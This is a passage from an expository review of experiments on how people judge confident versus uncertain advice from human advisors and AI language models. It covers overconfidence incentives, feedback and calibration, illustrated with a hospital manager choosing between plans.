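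| "The Cubs will probably win" | lower |

The experiments in the top two rows varied the advisor's manner, and participants reacted as the confidence heuristic predicts. Most of the others varied the stated certainty, and their results did not fit the heuristic. Participants did not rate advisors lower for giving odds or a range, and they rated advisors who gave exact odds above those who simply named a winner. They were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice when making their own predictions.

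People can rate an advisor highly and still pick someone else, so in the last two studies participants chose between two advisors. In one comparison, one advisor gave a certain prediction and the other gave an approximate chance. When the advisor who gave the chance came second, 82.4% of participants chose that advisor, and when that advisor came first, 83.8% did. Participants also preferred advisors who said that one team was "more likely" to win over advisors who claimed certainty.

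Participants penalized "probably" but not "more likely", which is odd because the two mean roughly the same thing and neither includes a number. Perhaps listeners take "more likely" as a statement about the two teams, and "probably" as the advisor backing away from a prediction just made. That is a guess, but the result shows that small changes in wording can matter even when the forecast hardly changes.

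### Why an inflated number could still win

Gaertig and Simmons concluded that "advisors do not have a realistic incentive to be overconfident". Their experiments support the narrower claim that advisors don't gain from replacing odds with certainty. The odds in those experiments were honest and came from betting markets. Price and Stone compared honest probabilities with inflated ones and found that people preferred advisors who gave the inflated ones.

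The two sets of results are therefore more compatible than they seem. People may dislike hearing that something *will* happen when they know it might not, and still prefer a high probability to a moderate one. This is consistent with Gaertig and Simmons's seventh study, run in a laboratory, in which participants' preference for uncertain advice over certain advice was stronger when the advice stated a larger probability. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* raises the question of whether people really prefer a 95% prediction to a 100% one, and suggests that claims of complete certainty may lack credibility.

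If so, the most persuasive way to describe a plan with a 60% chance of success may be "There is about a 90% chance that this will work." That sentence combines the careful wording that people liked in one set of experiments with the kind of extreme estimate they liked in the other. This is an inference from separate studies, but it suggests that asking proposers for numbers won't by itself stop them from benefiting from exaggeration.

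The hospital manager's choice also differs because she is choosing between plans. "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" and "The Cubs will win" lead to the same bet, so a participant loses nothing by preferring the advisor who gives odds. For the manager, "This will work" and "This has about a 60% chance of working" describe different plans. If she believes both statements, she should take the first plan, however much she admires the second proposer's candor. She will choose the honest proposer only if she also doubts the confident one.

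Baseball fans are used to doubting predictions of a certain win, since even the best teams lose often. A manager who has never moved patient records to new software may not know whether certain success is plausible.

The number of forecasts may also explain some of the difference. Price and Stone's students saw several forecasts from each advisor, while participants in the first six sports studies got each piece of advice from a new person. A single flat prediction about one game can look reckless, whereas a list of extreme probabilities may suggest more strongly that the advisor has studied every company. Whether participants rated advisors or chose between them explains less, because Gaertig and Simmons found no general preference for certainty with either measure.

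### Adding a range to a best guess

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice …*, tested whether adding a range around a best guess about a quantity, such as a cost or a completion date, makes people more or less willing to follow the guess. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants and preregistered each one, recording their plans before collecting data.

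In a typical study, participants first predicted how many points two football teams would score in total. They then saw a statistical model's prediction, such as 45 points. Half saw only that number, while the others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's, and earned up to 25 cents if the one they submitted was close.

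In 11 of the 12 studies, the range made people more likely to follow the advice, and the increase was statistically significant in seven of them. The increase was usually small. In the largest study, which had 3,842 participants, the share of choices that went to the model rose from 30.4% to 33.1%. The biggest increase came when participants had to choose once for all of their games, and the share who picked the model rose from 10.4% to 17.5%. In the remaining study, the share fell from 50.6% to 49.6%.

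The effect also appeared outside sports. In July 2020, participants predicted how many confirmed COVID-19 deaths the United States would have by August 1, and could revise their answers after seeing a model's forecast. Giving a range raised participants' average reliance on the forecast from 0.48 to 0.52, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely).

Adding a range helped honest advisors, but it worked just as well for bad advice. In one baseball study, a human advisor made random predictions that were worse than participants' own, yet adding a range raised the share who followed the advisor from 31.1% to 35.4%. Another study gave some people good advice and others random advice. People could tell the difference to some extent, since they followed the good advice more often, but the effect of the range did not depend on the quality of the advice. A proposer could therefore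 gain a little approval by attaching a range to a cost estimate, whether or not the range is based on any analysis.

The studies also don't show that people accept wide ranges as readily as narrow ones. In the last study, some participants read that there was a 75% chance that the answer was between 50 and 62, and others that there was a 95% chance that it was between 46 and 66. The two groups followed the advice about equally often, 40.6% and 40.8% of the time, compared with 34.8% when the advice included no range. But the two ranges express nearly the same uncertainty, since both imply a standard deviation of about 5 if the errors follow a normal distribution. A test of overprecision would compare the 95% range with one that is too narrow, such as 53 to 59, but is also labeled 95%.

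Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons why ranges persuade. The first is that a range makes the advice more credible. In the last study, participants rated the same best guess as more accurate when it came with a range (about 5.7 versus 5.4 on a nine-point scale). The second is that a range can show participants that their own guesses are implausible. Of the 11 studies where the researchers could check this, the range significantly increased advice-following in eight among people whose guesses fell outside it, but in only two among people whose guesses fell inside it.

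That second reason could give overconfident advisors an advantage. If a range is too narrow, more people's own estimates fall outside it, so it might persuade more of them to give up those estimates. Gaertig and Simmons calculated their ranges from real data and did not test this. Their participants also chose between an advisor and themselves, while the hospital manager has to choose between two proposers and may have no estimate of her own.

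### "I am uncertain" and "it is uncertain"

An advisor who admits uncertainty can present it as a gap in her own knowledge or as a feature of the situation. In *When leaders disclose uncertainty*, Løhre and Teigen (2023) tested whether this choice affects how competent a leader seems. Their scenarios are closer to choosing a plan than a bet on baseball is. In one, the head of a technology company can afford only one of two projects, and writes to staff that "it is quite uncertain which project has the greater promise" but that the company will invest in Project A. Other participants read "I am quite uncertain" instead, or one of two versions that replaced "uncertain" with "certain". In a second scenario, a health minister chooses a strategy against an outbreak of resistant bacteria.

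The table gives average ratings of the leaders on seven-point scales. The first study had 259 participants and the second, a preregistered replication, had 632.

| What the leader wrote | First study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| "I am quite certain" | 4.93 | 5.22 |
| "It is quite certain" | 4.72 | 5.23 |
| "It is quite uncertain" | 4.69 | 4.10 |
| "I am quite uncertain" | 3.82 | 3.58 |

In the first study, leaders who attributed the uncertainty to the situation scored almost as high as leaders who said "It is quite certain". In the replication, they scored more than a point lower than the certain leaders, and leaders who wrote "I am quite uncertain" scored half a point lower still. The gap between the two kinds of uncertainty shrank from 0.89 to 0.47 standard deviations. The replication deserves more weight because it was larger, and it suggests that attributing uncertainty to the situation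 reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it.

A third study, with 221 participants, found no significant difference between the two wordings. A poster on the same data, Løhre and Teigen's *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, reports that among leaders who made a choice, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations in the expected direction, which a study of that size could easily miss. Across their experiments, Løhre and Teigen estimate an advantage of 0.45 standard deviations for "it is uncertain", with a plausible range of 0.16 to 0.74.

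Expressing uncertainty hurt these leaders more than it hurt the sports advisors, probably because their messages were less useful. Someone who reads "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" at least knows which way to bet, and how strongly. A leader who says "It is quite uncertain which project has the greater promise" is close to saying 50–50, and then picks Project A without giving a reason. People seem more willing to accept doubt when the leader's decision follows from it. In the third study, leaders who responded to the uncertainty by gathering more information averaged 5.22, compared with 4.38 for those who chose anyway.

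Wording can also make a leader look better on one quality and worse on another. Løhre and Teigen asked 187 people to directly compare two managers, one who said "it is uncertain" and one who said "I am uncertain". Participants judged the first manager more competent and the second more honest, and the effect on honesty was larger. A judge looking for competence could therefore pick a different manager than a judge looking for honesty.

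When Løhre and Teigen asked people directly, 67% preferred a leader who would openly say "it is uncertain" to one who would play the uncertainty down. The figure was 58% when the leader would say "I am uncertain" instead. So people may ask for openness and still think less of a leader who provides it. Surveys of what users want from advisors are therefore a poor substitute for observing which advisors they choose.

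### Who takes confidence for expertise

People can react to an advisor's confidence in opposite ways, which an average would hide. Palmeira and Heath gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers tended to see high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to see it as a sign of incompetence and rated moderately confident advisors as more expert. This reversal appeared both when people evaluated one forecaster and when they chose between forecasters, in tests that covered financial advice, product performance and sports.

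The reversal disappeared when the context suggested that certainty was justified. A reflective person may distrust a forecaster who is sure about a football game but trust one who is equally sure about something predictable. That is sensible, but it means a confident proposer gains by making the task look predictable. If the hospital manager reads that hundreds of similar moves at other hospitals have gone smoothly, "This will work" may stop sounding rash to her, even if those hospitals had simpler records.

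In Price and Stone's third experiment, students with a higher *need for cognition*, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, seemed to be more drawn to the overconfident advisor. This need not contradict the result about trick questions, because enjoying effortful thinking is different from catching a trick question. Someone who likes analysis might be impressed by an advisor who appears to have done a lot of it.

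Palmeira and Heath also found that when an advisor made several predictions, more variation in stated confidence made the advisor seem more expert. An advisor could gain by lowering average confidence while varying it more. Suppose one proposer gives four plans a 90% chance each, and another gives them 95%, 80%, 60% and 45%. The second proposer averages only 70% but appears able to tell which plans are better. Variation is a better cue than confidence alone, but it's easy to imitate, because anyone can vary the numbers without knowing which plans are better.

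The effect of confidence probably also depends on the kind of task. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* that confidence should have the most influence on matters of judgment, where people find it hard to explain their reasons. When a question has a demonstrably right answer, someone who knows it can sometimes persuade others by argument without sounding sure. A plan contains both kinds of question. The proposer can show that the backup will fit on the new servers, but will find it much harder to demonstrate that the whole move has a 60% chance of finishing by Monday. If they are right, how confident the proposer sounds should influence the manager most when she reads the overall forecast.

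### How far small bets resemble plans

The stakes in these experiments were low. In the 2023 sports studies, participants received $1 to $1.50 for taking part and could earn up to $3.50 more for accuracy. Løhre and Teigen recruited people from the United Kingdom and Ireland through Prolific, a site for online studies, and paid them about £1 or less to rate fictional leaders. Price and Stone's participants were students. Larger stakes might make people check an advisor's claims more carefully, but they might also make someone who has to defend the decision later more eager to hear that nothing can go wrong.

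Only Løhre and Teigen's final study included managers, and it asked them about their own conduct. Of 301 people with management experience, 52.5% said they had given others an honest picture of the uncertainty in a decision they remembered making. Openness is the more flattering answer, so this is weak evidence of what managers do, and it doesn't show which proposals they approve.

Sports are convenient to study because games end within hours and betting markets supply good probabilities. These features also make it easy to see through false certainty. Participants in the 2023 basketball and football studies also saw each team's record and scoring averages before making a prediction. The hospital manager has no betting market for software moves, and this may be the first such plan she has read.

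The payments also don't reflect the main harm of believing an inflated claim. A fan who thinks the Cubs are certain to win places the same bet as one who thinks they have a 57% chance, and if the Cubs lose, both miss out on the same few cents. A manager who was that certain of her plan would also have no paper charts to fall back on if it failed.

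## Experiments on human advisors who compete or are found out

Most of the advisors in those experiments had nothing to gain from being chosen. Researchers had written their lines or taken their odds from betting markets, so the results show how people respond to confidence but not how advisors adjust to that response. Studying that requires real people selling advice, some of them in competition.

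### Selling advice with and without rivals

Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran experiments in which participants tried to sell their advice to others. In the first, several advisors competed for customers. In the second, each advisor had one customer and no rivals. In both experiments, advisors were overconfident and their overconfidence helped them sell, but those who faced rivals were more overconfident.

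A 2009 *New Scientist* article, reproduced in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, describes an experiment by Moore that appears to be part of the same work. Volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each advisor was, but not which weights the advisor had picked.

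The more confident advisors found more buyers from the start, and advisors gave increasingly precise answers as the rounds went on. This increase disappeared in a version where each buyer could only take or leave a single advisor's advice, which suggests that competition between advisors, rather than practice, caused it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why rivals could matter. Suppose, as in the earlier model of two rivals, that buyers respond to stated certainty with a strength of $k = 10$, so that each of four advisors gets a share of buyers proportional to $e^{10r}$, where $r$ is the certainty the advisor claims. If all four claim 60%, each sells to 25% of buyers. An advisor who raises the claim to 80% while the others stay at 60% sells to 71%, but if all four claim 80%, each is back to 25%. An advisor with no rivals, whose customer gives her own guess the weight of a 40% claim,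 already makes the sale 88% of the time by claiming 60%, and claiming 80% raises that only to 98%. The same exaggeration therefore gains 46 percentage points when the three rivals don't match it and 10 when there are no rivals, though the contrast is weaker if customers trust their own guesses more.

Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, describe the same process among politicians as a confidence "arms race". It can end with voters learning nothing from politicians' claims, as in the cheap-talk models.

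The hospital manager who asks four AI systems for plans instead of one might therefore see higher claims for two reasons. First, the selection effect that Smith and Winkler described raises the winning claim even if every proposer is honest. Second, competition may raise all the claims, including the losers', as it did in Moore's experiment.

In later rounds, Moore's buyers tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong before, but their attraction to confidence more than outweighed this. Timing also favors the overconfident advisor, because a bold claim attracts buyers immediately, while an error can put them off only in later rounds. No rounds follow the eighth, so an error there puts off no buyers. A manager who is planning a single weekend is in the same position, with no later round in which to avoid an advisor who was wrong.

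If all advisors are equally good, buyers lose little by choosing the most confident one, as long as they don't believe the advisors' stated confidence. In Radzevick and Moore's third experiment, advisors differed in quality, so buyers could gain by telling good ones from bad, but competition still made advisors overconfident.

According to the *New Scientist* article, Moore said that following the most confident person often makes sense, because people give narrower ranges on subjects they know better. His buyers also had very little else to judge by, and they couldn't see the advice until they had paid for it. The hospital manager can read each plan and ask about the backup, so stated certainty probably influences her less than it influenced them.

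### Why advisors exaggerate even when it costs them

Radzevick and Moore's advisors were overconfident even without rivals. This may not have been a sales tactic, because people are often overconfident in private too. To separate these explanations, *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (Van Zant, 2021) compared advisors, who announced their judgments to someone else, with people who made judgments only for themselves. Across four experiments and a survey of professional advisors, advisors expressed more overconfidence than people judging for themselves.

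The usual explanation for advisors' overconfidence is that they learn that confidence attracts customers. Van Zant quotes Radzevick and Moore as saying that customers who reward confidence without adequately penalizing errors are "getting what they paid for". If this fully explained the overconfidence, advisors should tone down their claims once customers start penalizing errors. They should even become less overconfident than private decision-makers, who have no customers to lose.

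Van Zant had advisors make repeated judgments and gave them noisy feedback that overconfidence was hurting them more than it helped. The advisors remained more overconfident than private decision-makers even after recipients had punished them for it.

In the experiments, advisors deliberately expressed more confidence than they privately had when they knew others would assess their competence and when looking competent served their own interests. Van Zant calls this strategic self-promotion, where "strategic" means that people do it because they think it works, though they may be wrong. The results were not explained by advisors talking themselves into believing their claims or thinking that a firm answer would be more helpful to the recipient.

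This is a problem for controlling exaggeration with penalties. In the earlier penalty model, proposers know the penalty and choose the claim that benefits them most. Van Zant's advisors had evidence that exaggerating didn't help them and kept doing it. One reason may be that outcomes are noisy, so an inflated claim often looks justified. Van Zant also raises the possibility of habit. Advisors may have found over many years that confidence helps them get ahead, and a session of feedback from one recipient is weak evidence against that. A large penalty, applied consistently for years, might therefore still work. But the result suggests reducing what advisors gain from looking competent as well as penalizing their errors.

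Private beliefs are hard to measure because, as Moore and Bazerman point out, people give very different answers about their confidence depending on how the researcher words the question. Someone who seems very overconfident when asked "how sure are you of this answer?" may be less sure when asked for the likelihood of each of many possible answers. Comparing advisors with private decision-makers on the same question avoids some of this difficulty, because the wording affects both groups.

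Motives are even harder to establish outside a laboratory, where there is seldom a record of what an advisor privately thought. Moore and Bazerman describe an exception. In early 2020, President Trump repeatedly told Americans that the coronavirus would disappear. In a recorded interview that March, he told the journalist Bob Woodward that he liked to play it down because he didn't want to create a panic. The recording shows that his public confidence exceeded his private view, but not whether he was trying to protect the public or himself.

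### When the judge sees who was right

Judges might restrain overconfident advisors by trusting them less when a confident claim turns out to be wrong. Price and Stone's study gives little reason to expect this, since its students preferred the overconfident financial advisor. But *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes studies from 2007 and 2008 in which Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that people did withdraw their trust. Participants read hypothetical testimony from eyewitnesses to a crime. Their trust in a confident witness fell sharply when they learned that the witness had made an error, but it fell much less when the witness had been less confident.

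Tenney and colleagues proposed that people initially presume a speaker is well calibrated, so with nothing else to go on, they believe the more confident witness. Once they have evidence of how that witness's confidence relates to accuracy, they rely on that instead. On this view, speakers lose credibility when their confidence proves unjustified.

Sah and colleagues tested this with real incentives and a task much like Moore's. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten people from photographs of their heads and shoulders. For each photograph, they assigned probabilities to 14 ten-pound ranges from 90 to 230 pounds. Each participant then got advice from one fictional advisor, who had supposedly seen full-body pictures. The advice took the form "Your advisor is 65% confident that the person's weight is between 90–99 lbs". Participants could then revise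 their estimates, and more accurate estimates improved their chances of winning a $100 prize.

The researchers varied confidence and accuracy separately. Confident advisors said they were 95% certain on average, and unconfident ones 30%. Accurate advisors were right about all of the first five photographs, while inaccurate ones were wrong about all five, by two to four ranges. Participants learned the true weight each time, so they couldn't miss the errors. The table shows how credible they found each advisor at the end, on a five-point scale. The last column, calculated from the average stated certainty, gives the chance that a calibrated advisor would have produced that record.

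| Advisor | Credibility | Chance of this record if calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 95% sure, right five times | 4.00 | 77% |
| 30% sure, right five times | 3.67 | 0.2% |
| 30% sure, wrong five times | 2.84 | 17% |
| 95% sure, wrong five times | 2.23 | 1 in 3 million |

Confidence raised participants' ratings of the accurate advisor and lowered their ratings of the inaccurate one, as Tenney and colleagues would predict. But accuracy mattered much more. The advisor who was right five times while claiming to be only 30% sure was badly calibrated, yet participants still rated that advisor far above either inaccurate one. In a second study, participants rated accurate advisors about equally whether or not the advisors had sounded sure.

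The last column also shows how strong the evidence was, since an honest advisor who claimed 95% confidence would almost never miss five times in a row. Moore's buyers kept favoring confident advisors, but they presumably saw much less clear-cut records. They also had several advisors competing for their money, whereas each of Sah and colleagues' participants had only one advisor and could fall back on their own estimate.

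Ratings are one thing and influence is another. Sah and colleagues also measured how far participants moved toward the advice:

$$\text{persuasiveness} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}|}$$

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 164 scores 0.70 for persuasion, close to the study's average of 0.71. The formula ignores direction, so moving away from the advice also counts as being persuaded, which could inflate the scores of advisors whom participants distrusted. Accurate advisors averaged 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54. Confidence made no clear difference, and there was no sign that it hurt inaccurate advisors in particular. The overconfident advisor had a worse reputation than the modest but equally inaccurate one, but about as much influence, so a proposer who needs approval for one plan might accept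 the damage to its reputation.

### When checking has a price

In the first study, participants could learn whether the advisor was right without any effort. In the second study, which had 377 participants and used five photographs, some participants got free feedback on the advisor's accuracy, some got none, and some could buy it. The table gives the average persuasiveness of confident and unconfident advisors in each group.

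| Feedback on the advisor | Confident | Unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| For sale, participant didn't buy | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| For sale, participant bought | 0.67 | 0.68 |

When feedback was free, the difference between confident and unconfident advisors was small enough to be due to chance. Without feedback, when nobody could check the advisors, confident advisors had an advantage of 0.33 over unconfident ones. This was slightly more than the 0.29 advantage that accurate advisors had over inaccurate ones when feedback was free.

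Participants gave accurate, confident advisors a credibility score of 4.41 when they could see the advisors' accuracy and 3.54 when they couldn't. But they moved their estimates about equally far toward the advice, by 0.84 when they could see the accuracy and 0.89 when they couldn't. They seem to have noticed that the advisors were unproven without giving their advice less weight.

The results for the group that could buy feedback are the most relevant to plans, since checking a plan usually takes time or money. About 44% of these participants bought feedback at least once, and they bought it at 22% of their opportunities. Buying so little wasn't necessarily lazy, because feedback was expensive and arrived only after the final estimate for that photograph. Its price was one lottery ticket, half the maximum a participant could earn on a photograph. Feedback on the first photograph would earn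 back its price only if it raised the participant's winnings on the other four by an average of a quarter of a ticket each, and feedback on the last photograph couldn't earn back its price.

Feedback cost the same whichever advisor participants had, but they bought it less often when the advisor was confident. Among participants with an unconfident advisor, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. The averages were 1.58 and 0.63 purchases, respectively. The advisor's actual accuracy did not affect how often participants bought feedback.

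That choice is circular, because someone who believes an advisor's 95% expects feedback to show that the advisor was right, and so sees little reason to pay for it. Likewise, a hospital manager who reads "This will work" may not call another hospital that used the same software, although one call could tell her more than that sentence did.

Participants who bought feedback were equally persuaded by confident and unconfident advisors. Checking may not be what stopped them from relying on confidence, because, as Sah and colleagues warn, participants chose whether to buy feedback. The buyers may have been more skeptical to begin with. The comparison between free feedback and none doesn't have this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned people to those groups.

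These ratings allow a rough estimate of how often judges need to see results before confidence stops helping an advisor. In the second study, when feedback was free, confidence raised an accurate advisor's credibility by 0.14 points and lowered an inaccurate advisor's by 0.59. Without feedback, it raised credibility by 0.34 points regardless of accuracy. For an advisor with a 60% chance of being accurate, confidence lowers the average rating by 0.15 points if judges always see the results and raises it by 0.34 if they never do. Confidence stops helping this advisor when judges see the results about 69% of the time. The 0.14-point gain may be due to chance, and without it the threshold is about 59%. Judges would have to see more than half of the results even with records of five straight successes or failures, which make an advisor's accuracy unusually obvious.

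### When there is no claim to check

Feedback is useful only if the judge can connect it to something the advisor said. Vullioud and colleagues (2017) treat confidence as a kind of commitment, in which a speaker who sounds sure accepts a greater loss of trust if the message turns out to be wrong, which gives the listener a reason to believe it. Van Zant cites their study, along with work by Tenney and by Sah, as evidence that people punish overconfident advisors when they have clear feedback on the advisors' accuracy.

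A commitment has to be specific, though. If the proposer says "The records will be in place by 6 a.m. on Monday", the manager can check at that time whether they are. "Our approach is exceptionally robust" sounds just as sure but commits the proposer to almost nothing. If the move finishes on Tuesday, the proposer can say that a less robust approach would have taken until Thursday.

Showing confidence through tone and posture is even safer for the speaker. In 2019, Tenney and colleagues compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed through manner, and found that the latter was harder to punish. According to Moore and Bazerman, common signals include speaking first, speaking more, interrupting, a loud voice and an expansive posture. These are all easy to fake, and none contains a claim about performance that could later prove false. Moore and Bazerman also cite experiments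 in which the assertiveness of a speaker's tone was only weakly related to how confident the speaker claimed to be, or to the probability the speaker gave of being right, so tone is a poor guide even to what the speaker thinks.

Politicians seem to understand the advantage of being vague. Moore and Bazerman give the example of Joe Biden's promise to "build back better" after the pandemic, which was less risky than promising a particular rate of economic growth.

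A written plan has no posture or volume, which removes some of this problem. But a proposer can still use *puffery*, or vague praise of its own plan, which is also hard to hold against anyone. The advisors in the experiments with 95% and 30% claims gave numbers, so the results probably overstate how quickly judges would catch an advisor who avoids giving one.

Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found that overconfident people kept their status in groups even after others learned that they had overrated themselves. Van Zant cites this study in arguing that confident people often get ahead and are seldom penalized for overconfidence. The apparent conflict with the witness and photograph studies may arise because judges in those studies were rating someone whose only job was to be right about one kind of fact. Members of a group may value a colleague for many other reasons, which one inflated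 self-assessment needn't affect.

### Where nobody keeps score

Outside the laboratory, the judge often has to remember the claim, wait for the outcome and then look it up. Philip Tetlock's long study of expert political forecasters, published in 2005, is the best-known record of such a setting. Tetlock tracked the experts' accuracy, which their audiences did not, and found that the experts most in demand with the media tended to be more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Producers may have sought out experts who sounded sure, or experts may have learned to sound sure once they were on television, and this kind of comparison can't distinguish the two. But these experts evidently kept their audiences despite being wrong, which is roughly what one would expect from Sah and colleagues' results without feedback.

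Evidence from elections is similar, and hard to interpret for the same reason. Moore and Bazerman report that Harold Zullow and Martin Seligman coded the speeches of major-party US presidential candidates and found that the more optimistic candidate won nine elections out of ten. Voters may reward optimism, but a popular candidate, or an incumbent in a strong economy, has good reason to be optimistic and would probably win anyway.

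Separating these explanations requires changing people's confidence without changing their ability. Moore and Bazerman describe experiments in which Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Moore gave people a mathematics test, then told some that they had done very well and others that they had done poorly, regardless of their real scores. The two groups did about equally well on a second test. The result was the same with trivia quizzes and tests of athletic performance, endurance and attention.

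The researchers then asked observers to bet money on which group would do better. The observers knew that the researchers had assigned people to high or low confidence at random, but they still bet on the confident group. They may have thought that confidence causes success rather than reveals skill, so their bets don't quite fit the confidence heuristic. The same belief could lead a manager to choose the more confident proposer when people have to carry out the plan, though the results offer no evidence that confidence would help them do it.

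The hospital manager could check the proposer's claims against results herself, but she would learn little from a single weekend. Suppose a proposer claims a 90% chance of success, and she thinks it equally likely that the figure is honest or that the real chance is 60%. If the move fails, she should lower her belief that the proposer was honest from 50% to 20%. If it succeeds, she should raise it to 60%. A proposer who had inflated the claim would therefore gain her trust three times in five. Over many weekends she could detect the exaggeration, but only if someone had written down the 90% each time and compared it with what happened.

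## Experiments on how people judge confident AI answers

People reading an AI system's written answer usually have no face, tone of voice or record of its past accuracy to judge it by. If they don't know the subject, they may have little to go on except the wording. Researchers can therefore test the effect of sounding confident by changing a phrase. They have measured three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people rate a confident answer more highly, whether they rely on it instead of checking, and whether they miss errors in it.

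How people rate a confident answer may not match whether they act on it or how many of its errors they notice. A hospital manager might rate "This will work" highly for clarity and still phone another hospital before deciding. Or she might find the claim boastful but adopt the plan anyway because she is short of time. She might also read the plan carefully and act sensibly on the problems she finds, but miss others because the confident tone put her at ease. Her own ratings can't reveal the errors she missed, so a researcher needs someone else to count them.

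### Missing errors in assertive text

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarize news articles, describe products and explain how to do things. Before some requests, they added an instruction that raters never saw. One instruction was to answer authoritatively and persuasively, as an expert would, and another was to be cautious, defensive and uncertain. Two more were to use simple language and to use complex language.

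Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, then judged 1,500 of the outputs. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second checked each output for particular kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex each one was. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error.

The crowdworkers reported factual errors less often than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The pattern was the same for answers that misstated something in the request. The complexity of the language, however, hardly affected the crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors.

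However, the cautious prompt also raised the share of outputs that refused the request from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the error comparison and report that including them makes little difference to the conclusions. The remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer factual claims that could be wrong. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in them than in answers written without a style instruction, but the crowdworkers counted more.

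Length doesn't easily explain that reversal, because both counts cover the same kind of text. But the result depends on the researchers' own checking, which they acknowledge is not strictly unbiased.

The ratings for quality are harder to interpret. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, so each statistically accounts for a little under half of the variation in the other. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether sounding assertive raises quality ratings or good answers sound more assertive, perhaps because they have more to assert.

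Another of their experiments suggests how a hesitant tone could lead people to report too many errors. The researchers sometimes showed raters an answer to a different request. These answers were irrelevant but no less accurate than usual, yet raters marked them as having more factual errors. People who have decided that an answer is bad seem to judge its facts more harshly, and a reader put off by a cautious answer may do the same.

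Raters also gave factual errors fairly little weight. In an initial study of 900 outputs, refusals lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A refusal is obvious, but checking a fact can take several minutes. A hurried judge is therefore less likely to notice that a confident answer is wrong, and may not deduct much if she does.

High ratings don't require an assertive style. At the same rated quality, answers from the model Command 52B sounded less assertive than those from Llama 2 13B. Llama 2's developers had trained it with RLHF, which may have contributed to the difference, but the two models differed in so many other ways that the comparison is only weak evidence for this.

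### Relying on an opening phrase

Relying on a wrong answer can have serious consequences for readers, while merely rating it has none. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied reliance with a game in which people answered questions about countries' capitals with help from an AI agent called Marvin. They chose obscure countries so that participants would have to depend on Marvin's wording.

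In the first version, 25 people each saw 106 questions. Each question came with the beginning of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", but never an answer. Participants said whether they would rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

Participants relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when its reply began with a strengthener, but chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when it began with a hedge. They relied on plain statements about as often as on replies with strengtheners, so the difference came from hedging, and Marvin gained almost nothing by claiming to be certain.

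Models seldom hedge unless asked. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues put exam questions to nine models and found that most answers contained neither hedges nor strengtheners. Readers who treat a plain statement as a confident one will therefore trust most of what such models write. Explicit confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 47% of the answers with strengtheners were wrong.

It is reasonable to look up a hedged answer, since an honest speaker would hedge their weaker answers. Participants could also look up a capital city in seconds, but the hospital manager can't look up whether the software will be running on Monday, so she may respond to a hedge by choosing the rival's plan.

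Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, repeated this task with 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each person answered 30 questions in English and 30 in their other language, again seeing only the opening words. Separately, the researchers measured how often GPT-4o was wrong on exam questions when it used a strengthener, and multiplied this rate by how often people relied on strengtheners.

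| Language | People relied on strengtheners | GPT-4o was wrong when it used one | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

Reliance was well below Marvin's 90%, even in English. The two studies used different participants and phrases, so the reason for the gap is unclear. The last column is only a rough estimate of how often people would rely on a wrong answer. It combines behavior on questions about capitals with error rates on an exam, and it assumes that a wrong answer looks as good as a right one.

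GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, in keeping with how Japanese speakers commonly write and talk. But participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. They seem to have discounted the hedges as a habit of the language, much as Holmström's employer discounts effort that she expects from everyone. If so, training a model to hedge more often won't necessarily make its readers more careful, because they may come to treat hedges as politeness.

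### What feedback repairs

When participants saw only Marvin's opening phrases, their decisions had no consequences. Zhou and colleagues then ran versions in which participants saw full answers, half of them wrong, over 50 rounds and learned after each round how their decision had turned out. Participants earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up.

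The experiment had three settings, with 25 new participants in each. In the calibrated setting, Marvin used strengtheners with right answers and hedges with wrong ones. In the first 20 rounds, the overconfident Marvin also used strengtheners with five wrong answers, and the underconfident Marvin used hedges with five right answers. Both were perfectly calibrated for the remaining 30 rounds. The table shows the share of rounds in which participants correctly relied on a right answer or looked up a wrong one.

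| Setting | While Marvin was miscalibrated | After Marvin became calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

Participants in the calibrated setting averaged 97% over the whole game. People who had encountered an underconfident Marvin therefore recovered completely, but those who had encountered an overconfident one were still making mistakes at the end.

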